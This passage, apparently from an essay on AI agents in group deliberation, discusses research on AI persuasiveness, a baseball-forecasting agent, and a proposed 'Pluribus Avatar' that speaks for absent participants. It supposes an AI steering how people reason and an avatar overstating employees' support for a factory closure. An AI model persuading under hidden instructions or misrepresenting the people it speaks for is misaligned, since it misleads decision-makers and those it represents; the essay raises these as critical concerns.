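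The question is more urgent because Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were set up to persuade people, while the baseball agent was instructed to supply facts without giving an opinion. The difference between them therefore lies partly in their instructions, which the operator writes and group members may never see.

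Since facts alone did not improve forecasts of total runs, Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent could also recommend forecasting strategies. This might well raise accuracy, but the agent would then be telling people how to reason as well as what to consider. Members who know little about a subject would be the least able to object.

Rosenberg has a further plan for people who can't attend at the same time. A first group would deliberate, and AI agents would then represent its views to later groups or to one person at a time. He imagines a "Pluribus Avatar" that would speak for everyone who has taken part and that a manager could argue with. The people it represented would not be there to correct it, so if it overstated their support for closing a factory, the manager might believe that hundreds of employees had agreed to the closure.
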